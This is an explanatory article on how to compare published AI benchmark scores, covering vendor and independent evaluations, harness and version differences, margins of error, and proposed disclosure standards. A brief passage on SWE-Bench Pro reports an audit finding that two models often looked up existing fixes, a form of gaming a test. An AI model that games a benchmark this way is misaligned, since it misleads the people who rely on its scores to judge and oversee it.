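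Developers often reduce safeguards when they test for dangerous abilities, but they may leave them on for tests of ordinary work. According to a note from Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1, reproduced by the software company Vellum, the older Fable 5 received a zero on any AutomationBench task where its safeguards intervened. Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, but some of that gain may come from fewer interventions instead of better work. Counting blocked tasks as zero makes sense for a customer, who gets nothing from them, but it makes the two scores a poor measure of how much the model's skill improved.

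Missing tasks usually matter less. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks but used all 500 for later releases. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems. Omitting them could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and removing the same tasks from another evaluator's results for GPT-5 Mini lowered the model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

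#### Scores for other models

A launch table usually includes rival models and the developer's own older ones. The developer can copy a rival's published score, which was produced under the rival's settings, or run the test itself, with little incentive to find the settings that suit the rival best. Retesting makes the conditions more equal, but it can make the scores harder to compare with those in earlier tables. For example, when OpenAI changed its version of HealthBench, it recalculated its older models' scores, so they may not match the ones in its previous system cards.

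When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, a commenter on an online forum complained that the company had compared scores from different harnesses. According to the comment, OpenAI showed a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, although a note gave an estimate of around 30% for Sol with the harness used for Astra. If the commenter quoted the note correctly, OpenAI disclosed the mismatch, but a reader who looked only at the main figures would have overestimated the improvement from Sol to Astra. TNW also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, so articles about the same table may quote different numbers.

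### How outside evaluators produce theirs

Outside evaluators often have to test a model through the interface customers use, with its safeguards on. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Such scores reflect what a customer would get, but they can seriously understate what Fable 5 itself can do.

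Some evaluators can test versions of models that the public can't use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government body within NIST, unrelated to the similarly named CAIS. For the capability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards disabled. These safeguards are filters around a model, separate from its trained tendency to refuse. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of what the public can get from them.

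GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI ran it on its own servers, which avoided the provider faults described earlier. It chose a compressed version over the full model because Z.ai itself appeared to use a compressed version for customers. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the setup worked.

Independent evaluators can't always run the tests they want. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited them to selected tests. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models.

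#### Getting the best from an unfamiliar model

Developers have months to learn which prompts and tools suit their model, while outside evaluators may have only days. Z.ai recommends a prompt for mathematics that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI used it and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt mostly specifies a format, so the grader may have failed to recognise some correct answers when it was left out. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt could have concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated its scores.

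A better setup can raise the scores an independent evaluator measures. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested important models. The models' scores improved significantly, so the earlier results had understated their abilities.

CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, harness and token limit. It allows 500,000 "weighted" tokens per task, counting output in full but input at a reduced rate. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens plus 20 million that the model rereads from stored text. Even very large limits can be too low for some tests. UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its shorter hacking tasks, and performance was still improving at that limit.

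Independent results also tend to arrive later. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the model. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week, but it was preliminary and covered few tests. Until independent results appear, the developer's figures may be the only ones available.

An independent score can also change without a clear reason. On 8 July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. The Kimi K3 assessment, dated 23 July, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% and doesn't explain the difference.

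### Degrees of independence

An evaluator can be independent in some respects and not in others. The table compares who ran the tests, which version they had and who first published the results.

| Evaluation | Who ran the tests | Version tested | First publisher of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Public weights, on CAISI's servers | CAISI |
| CAISI on GPT-5.5, as a comparison for GLM-5.2 | CAISI | System-level safeguards disabled | CAISI |
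| SecureBio on GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | Pre-release versions | OpenAI |
| OpenAI on GPT-5.5, using CVE-Bench | OpenAI | OpenAI's choice | OpenAI |

A developer that publishes an outside evaluator's findings may control how much detail readers see. The findings can still be correct, and the summaries in the GPT-5.5 system card include several of the evaluators' warnings. An evaluator that depends on the developer for early access might also be reluctant to criticise it, though nothing in the card shows this happened.

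Any bias in a vendor's figures isn't necessarily upward, because developers sometimes benefit from a low score. A high hacking score advertises a capable model, but a low one supports the case that the model is safe to release. On UK AISI's corporate-network range, the GPT-5.5 card reports one complete run in ten, while the institute's published evaluation reports two in ten. With so few attempts, the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI understated the result.

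Evidence from customers can be even weaker. OpenAI quotes the trading firm Jane Street as saying that Astra achieved state-of-the-art results on the firm's internal coding benchmarks. An outside organisation made that judgment, but the quotation includes no score, and other evaluators can't repeat the test because it is private.

Developers also choose whether to mention an independent result. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* notes that both Anthropic and Google cite the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A company has more reason to quote the index when it is ahead.

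#### Money and ownership

Scale AI runs the SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard and keeps some of the benchmark's tasks private. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. The leaderboard now includes Meta's Muse Spark models, so Scale has a financial connection to one of the companies it ranks, though this doesn't show that it favours Meta. Outsiders can check scores on the public tasks by rerunning them, but they can't do this for the private tasks.

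Several companies have funded Epoch AI's work. OpenAI funded its FrontierMath benchmark, and Google DeepMind funded the research behind its capabilities index. OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many providers, paid for Epoch AI's use of its platform to compare those providers. Epoch AI disclosed this sponsorship and says it kept full editorial control. The comparison reported faults in services reached through OpenRouter, which is some evidence that the sponsorship didn't suppress unfavourable findings.

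CAISI doesn't sell models, but it is a US agency that compares American models with Chinese ones, and the US government has an interest in the result. It committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick tests after seeing which models did well. The set could still happen to suit American models. It also includes FrontierScience, which OpenAI developed, so even an independent evaluation can depend on a test written by one of the competitors.

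### Where the figures agree

Vendor-reported and independent scores agree most closely on GPQA Diamond, a simple test. In the comparison mentioned earlier, Epoch AI used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and found no statistically significant differences between its scores and the developers' own.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
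| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral's score came from a third party whose result the company endorsed, so only seven of these scores are vendor-reported. Six of the seven are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, at least six of seven would favour the developers about 6% of the time. Developers' scores may be slightly higher in general, perhaps because they use better settings or report a good run, but the data don't establish this. The data make large, widespread exaggeration on this test unlikely.

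Vendor-reported and independent scores can agree easily on GPQA Diamond because it needs no tools and the wording of the prompt seldom matters much for recent models. Larger gaps can still occur. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by 10 points. Gupta and colleagues found most of their significant gaps on SWE-Bench Pro, which does require tools.

### Where they differ

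The largest gaps come from harder tests on which the evaluators used different conditions.

| Model and test | Figure the developer promoted | Independent figure | Known or possible differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10%, Epoch AI | Model version, problem set, harness and compute |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 38.3% | 7.8%, ARC Prize | Public or semi-private games; stored reasoning and summaries |
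| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 62.7%, ARC Prize | Provider Adapter or Standard harness |

ARC Prize measured both of Astra's scores in the last row, and OpenAI promoted the higher one, so the row doesn't show a disagreement about how the model performed.

#### o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath using a large amount of computing power. No other model had exceeded 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured the released model at about 10%.

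Chance can't explain the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. With tests of that size, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the scores is about 7 points, less than half the actual gap.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and practical use, so its benchmark results could differ from the preview's. ARC Prize, which had tested the preview on its own puzzles, also reported that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI's original chart had included a lower score for o3 with less computing power, which was close to the score Epoch AI later found.

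These explanations make it unlikely that OpenAI invented the 25%. But the figure was a poor guide to the product customers eventually got, and the public couldn't find that out for four months. Epoch AI published its lower result even though OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

#### CAISI on DeepSeek and Z.ai

A developer's claim can be misleading even when an outsider confirms one of its scores. CAISI (2026) reports that DeepSeek's own data placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests placed it near GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond, so a general fault in how CAISI ran the model is unlikely to explain the difference.

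The choice of tests made a large difference, as CAISI's own scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics tests, average | 96.3% | 93.7% | +2.7 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
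| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |

DeepSeek's report didn't feature the three tests in the last rows. Anyone who saw only the first three rows would think the models were about equal. The mathematics scores are also so close to 100% that those tests could hardly have shown a large difference.

CAISI combined its results on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

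One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's model had seen the public tests, or that the company had trained it to do well on them. The model couldn't have benefited as much on PortBench, which is unpublished, or on ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks have had only limited exposure. But V4 Pro also did poorly on CTF-Archive, which is public. Although CAISI estimated that score from only some of the challenges, it still suggests that the model is weaker at certain kinds of work, whether or not it had seen the tasks.

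CAISI's setup may also have lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores. CAISI used the same simple harness for every model on the programming and hacking tests, and V4 Pro might do better with a different one. Reproducing a GPQA Diamond score shows that the model was running properly, but not that the harness suited it, because GPQA Diamond doesn't use a harness with tools.

CAISI agreed with one of Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 and disputed another. Z.ai called it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI agreed that this was probably true of programming and hacking combined. Z.ai also placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The two models were almost level on GPQA Diamond, at 91.4% and 90.9%,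 so here too the size of the gap depended heavily on the test.

### Exaggeration or weak testing

A developer can exaggerate a model's performance by publishing a false score, using unusually favourable settings or reporting only flattering tests. These comparisons contain little evidence of false scores. Epoch AI's results on GPQA Diamond closely matched developers' scores, and CAISI reproduced scores from both DeepSeek and Z.ai. The comparisons contain much stronger evidence of favourable choices, such as the amount of computing power used for o3's 25% score and the selection of tests in DeepSeek's report.

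There is also good evidence for the opposite explanation, that outsiders often fail to draw out a model's full ability. Epoch AI's upgrade raised scores on the same benchmark, and GLM-5.2 reached its best mathematics scores only with Z.ai's prompt. Astra scored far lower with ARC Prize's Standard harness than it did when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

An evaluator can test these explanations by running the released model with the developer's exact harness, prompts and compute budget. If the score matches the developer's, different settings caused the original gap. If it doesn't, the developer may have tested another version, or its figure may be wrong. The test requires the developer to publish its settings and provide the same model, but OpenAI, for example, never released the version of o3 it previewed.

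If the developer won't share its settings, the evaluator can try to improve its own. A large rise in the score would suggest that the first result understated the model's ability. For a fair comparison, the evaluator also has to put similar effort into rival models, or the results may become biased towards the developer instead of against it.

Unpublished tasks can help show whether a model's public scores depend on exposure to the tests. The evaluator would need to run public and private tasks of the same kind with the same harness. A poorly suited harness should lower the model's scores on both sets, whereas exposure should raise only its public score. CAISI's programming results come fairly close to this design. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench, with the same basic harness for both. Exposure would produce that pattern,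 but fixing bugs and translating programs are different tasks, and the margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain much of the difference.

Readers can also check whether an evaluator's scores are low for every developer. On SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS used a plain harness and scored GPT-5.4 below OpenAI's figure but Opus 4.6 above Anthropic's. Weak testing by CAIS could explain the GPT-5.4 gap, but neither weak testing nor vendor exaggeration can explain the Opus 4.6 gap, because Anthropic's own score was the lower one.

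## Deciding whether two published scores can be compared

A reader can reach one of three verdicts about two published scores. The scores are comparable if the evaluators tested both models in the same way, apart from differences too small to matter. They are comparable with a stated caution if they measure the same thing but some test condition differs or is unknown, and the reader can say how it might affect the gap between the scores. They are not comparable if they measure different things, or if a known difference in conditions could easily explain the whole gap.

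The order of the checks below matters because failing an early one often makes the later ones pointless. If a publisher doesn't state a setting, that setting may differ between the two scores, so the best possible verdict is "comparable with a stated caution".

1. Same test, version and split. Scores from different tests are not comparable. Scores from different versions or splits aren't either, unless the publisher lists the changed tasks and there are too few of them to close the gap. For tests on the live web, the date matters too. Zhu and colleagues cite a check of BrowseComp which found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible.
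2. Same metric and number of attempts. If these differ, the reader needs to find a matching figure. The exception is when the model with the stricter rule is ahead. A model's pass@1 can't exceed its pass@5 on the same attempts, so a model with 60% at pass@1 beats one with 50% at pass@5 under either rule.
3. Same harness and compute budget. If these differ, any claim about the models alone needs a caution.
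4. Same treatment of leaks and faulty tasks. If the publisher gives the number of affected tasks, the reader can count them all as failures for the leading model. If it still leads, the order stands. If it doesn't, the scores can't show which model is better until someone reruns those tasks.
5. A gap larger than chance. If the gap is smaller than the margin of error, the scores are still comparable, but they don't show which model is better.
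6. Who ran each test. One evaluator testing both models is best, because its unstated settings are more likely to match. Two evaluators call for a caution even if their stated settings agree.

The last check also applies within a single table. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) shows that OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.9% on a test of work in a computer terminal. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard has the same score for Opus 4.8, so OpenAI may have copied it, but the leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at only 83.4%. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by 9.1 points in OpenAI's table and by 4.5 on the leaderboard.

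### OSWorld 2.0: full completion and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can carry out long jobs on a desktop computer, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores are not comparable because the first counts only tasks completed in full, while the second includes partial credit.

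Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the grader gives the task a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, defines the two measures for N tasks as

partial credit = 100 × (sum of all s) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

If the checkpoints carry equal weight, an agent that meets 26 of 27 on every task scores 96% when each checkpoint earns partial credit and 0% when a task counts only if the agent meets every checkpoint.

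The paper also gives Opus 4.8's partial-credit score, 54.8%, which cuts Astra's lead from 52 points to 17.8. The remaining gap is probably not due to chance. Partial-credit scores vary no more than pass/fail scores with the same average, so the usual formula gives a maximum margin of error of about 13 points for 108 tasks.

The 54.8% and 72.6% scores can be compared, but with caution, because the benchmark has several releases and setups. Opus 4.8 attempted all 108 tasks, with up to 500 steps for each. *RSIAgent* used a release dated 8 August and reported results for only the 82 tasks that run offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used a June release and let its agent run shell commands, whereas most of the official baselines used only the graphical interface. A reader would need to know which release, tasks, step limit and tools OpenAI used before attributing the 17.8-point gap to the models.

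The reader also can't convert Astra's 72.6% into a full-completion score without knowing its average on the tasks it didn't finish. Opus 4.8 averaged about 43% on its unfinished tasks, since (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) is 0.43. If Astra's average was the same, it completed about 52% of the benchmark, but if its average was 65%, it completed about 22%, close to Opus 4.8's 20.6%.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0: a lead of five or six tasks

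Anthropic reports 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 60%.

The version number is the first thing to check. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, version 4.0 removed eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised another 20. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* reports that the compute and time allowances also changed. The best score when version 3.0 launched was 34.4%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the test changed, the rise from 34.4% to 66.4% doesn't measure progress between models. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updated graders, so its scores should also be treated separately. Model names can mislead too. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%, but Anthropic tested an earlier model.

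Both of Anthropic's scores are for the same version, and its lead of 8.5 points amounts to between five and six tasks. With 66 tasks, the margin of error on the gap is about 16 points if the scores are treated as independent, and typically about 12 in a paired comparison. The lead could therefore be due to chance.

Artificial Analysis scored Astra at 60%, which is 2.1 points, or between one and two tasks, above Anthropic's figure of 57.9%. This difference gives no reason to think that Anthropic tested its rival unfairly, though a moderate disadvantage could go undetected in a test this small. Using the 60% score would cut Opus 5.5's lead to 6.4 points, but the two models' scores would then come from different evaluators.

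The harness could also change which model ranks higher. Anthropic's figures compare the models themselves if it used one harness with the same limits for both, but if it ran each model in its developer's own agent, as was done for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the version 3.0 launch results, they compare each model combined with its agent. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, while Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points when both run in the plain Terminus 2 harness. Both gaps are within the margins of error, so neither ranking is reliable.

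Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) compares Opus 5.5 and Astra in the same harness, Terminus 2. Opus 5.5 scored 87.64% and Astra 87.27%, a difference of about a third of one task. This is only weak evidence that the models are equally good at the harder tasks in version 4.0, because scores this high leave less room for a gap to appear.

Anthropic's two figures can be compared, with some caution about the harness, but they don't establish that Opus 5.5 is better than Astra at this kind of work. Task-by-task results for both models in the same harness would be much stronger evidence.

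### One model's scores on four tests

The table applies the checks to GPT-5.6 Sol, with Irregular's CyScenarioBench as the cyber range. Each row compares Sol with another model or set of results.

| Sol's result | Compared with | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp: 90.4%, from OpenAI | Claude Opus 4.6: 83.7% with one agent, from Anthropic | Comparable with a caution about setup and date |
| SWE-Bench Pro: 64.6%, from OpenAI | Claude Fable 5: 80.3%, from Anthropic | Comparable with a caution about harnesses and leaked fixes |
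| CVE-Bench: a curve across reasoning efforts, from OpenAI | Scores on version 2.1.0, from *CyberEvolver* | Not comparable without matching versions and settings |
| CyScenarioBench: 27% average success, from Irregular | GPT-6 Astra: 59% average success, from Irregular | Comparable |

The 6.7-point gap on BrowseComp is larger than chance would usually produce with 1,266 questions. But Opus 4.6 scored 86.6% when several agents shared the work, which would close more than 40% of the gap. The comparison therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI used one agent or several. The two companies also ran the test at different times, and Anthropic corrected its score for leaked answers.

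Fable 5 leads Sol by 15.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, about three times the margin of error. But changing the harness has moved another model's score on this test by more than that, and a separate audit found that both models often looked up existing fixes. The scores support the claim that Fable 5 passed more tasks in Anthropic's setup than Sol did in OpenAI's, but they don't show how much better Fable 5 is at programming.

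OpenAI's CVE-Bench curve is useful for comparing Sol with other models on the same chart at the same reasoning effort. The CyScenarioBench averages are the easiest to compare because they come from one assessment by one evaluator. But they cover only ten or eleven scenarios, so Astra's lead could be quite different on new ones.

### What publishers need to disclose

A reader can make all six checks only if the publisher states:

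- the model version, reasoning effort and safeguards
- the benchmark version, the split, any missing tasks and, for live-web tests, the date
- the metric, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals
- the harness version, tools and prompts, and the limits on tokens, turns, time and hardware
- how the evaluator looked for leaks and faulty tasks, and how it scored them
- results for each task, or at least a margin of error and the method behind it
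- who produced each score, including those for rival models

Developers sometimes publish much of the information needed to compare scores. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of notes on an earlier version of the Terminal-Bench test, lists Anthropic's settings for Claude Mythos Preview's score of 82%, including the harness, five attempts at each of 89 tasks, maximum reasoning effort, a budget of one million tokens per task, and the time and hardware limits. According to the notes, OpenAI used a specialised harness for GPT-5.4's 75.1%, so the comparison is inexact.

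#### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run. Each score has a path that identifies its benchmark, split and metric, so two scores with the same label but different metrics stay separate. The public version covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

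The cards carry four signals: whether the record has the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether reported scores for the same model agree. The last is the comparability signal. It raises a flag when

(highest score − lowest score) / (length of the scale) > 0.05

On a scale from 0 to 100%, this means a gap of more than 5 percentage points. The system applies the rule to scores from one source under different setups and to scores from different sources, and it lists the settings that differ.

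The earlier SWE-Bench Pro results show how the rule works across sources. For Claude Opus 4.6, CAIS reported 56.7%, Scale AI 51.9% and Anthropic 53.4%. The spread is 4.8 points, so the rule does not flag it. For GPT-5.4, CAIS's two runs average 52.6%, while OpenAI reported 57.7% and Scale AI 59.1%. The rule flags this spread of 6.5 points.

An unflagged score may still be unsafe to compare with a rival's. A shift of 4.8 points would reverse GPT-5.4's 4.3-point lead in the developers' own figures. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the same for every metric and ignores sampling error. A 5-point gap is strong evidence of a difference on a test with thousands of questions, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it amounts to only about three tasks. The cards also have no structured field for contamination controls yet, so they help little with the check for leaks.

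#### How often the facts are missing

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every record for agent benchmarks lacked the evaluation plan and limits. In 180 cases reported by both a developer and an outsider, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

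These figures probably overstate how much publishers leave out, because the records come from a community collection that may not capture everything in a long system card. Anthropic's settings for Mythos Preview, for example, included a token budget and time limits. But a reader who relies on leaderboards and databases would still face the gaps that Reuel and colleagues measured.

For 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have no second score to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%) differed by more than the threshold. Some of those disagreements may be errors in matching records. In a sample check, the system identified models correctly 98.3% of the time but benchmarks only 77.4% of the time. One reported disagreement is between scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2"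 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the scores may belong to different models.

#### Harness disclosure and its costs

Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a Harness Card describing how the harness runs the model, which tools it offers, what it keeps in context, when it retries, what it logs, how it checks the work and what permissions it gives. Evaluators could still use different harnesses, as long as they describe the ones they used.

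Some developers will object to publishing their harness because it is part of their product. Commercial agents are often closed-source, and detailed prompts and recovery rules could help competitors. These developers could instead publish the harness's version, tools and limits, and add a score from an open harness. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard already lists GPT-5.5 with both Codex and Terminus 2. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the Codex score, but they could see how much the proprietary harness might be contributing.

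Disclosing the harness doesn't stop a developer from trying many harnesses and publishing only the best result. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether disclosure is enough or evaluators should also standardize the harness. Their preferred experiment tests at least two models on two harnesses, which requires at least four sets of runs and is expensive for long tasks.

The cards also create paperwork, which Reuel and colleagues try to limit by extracting information from existing records and accepting incomplete ones. They warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, even though a badly designed test can be thoroughly documented.

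Keeping a test's tasks private protects against leaks, but it also prevents readers from looking for faulty ones. For example, readers can't inspect the 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test run by Artificial Analysis. The evaluator can still publish the version, the settings and task-by-task results, but someone outside the organisation would have to see the tasks, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, to find out whether the graders reject correct solutions.
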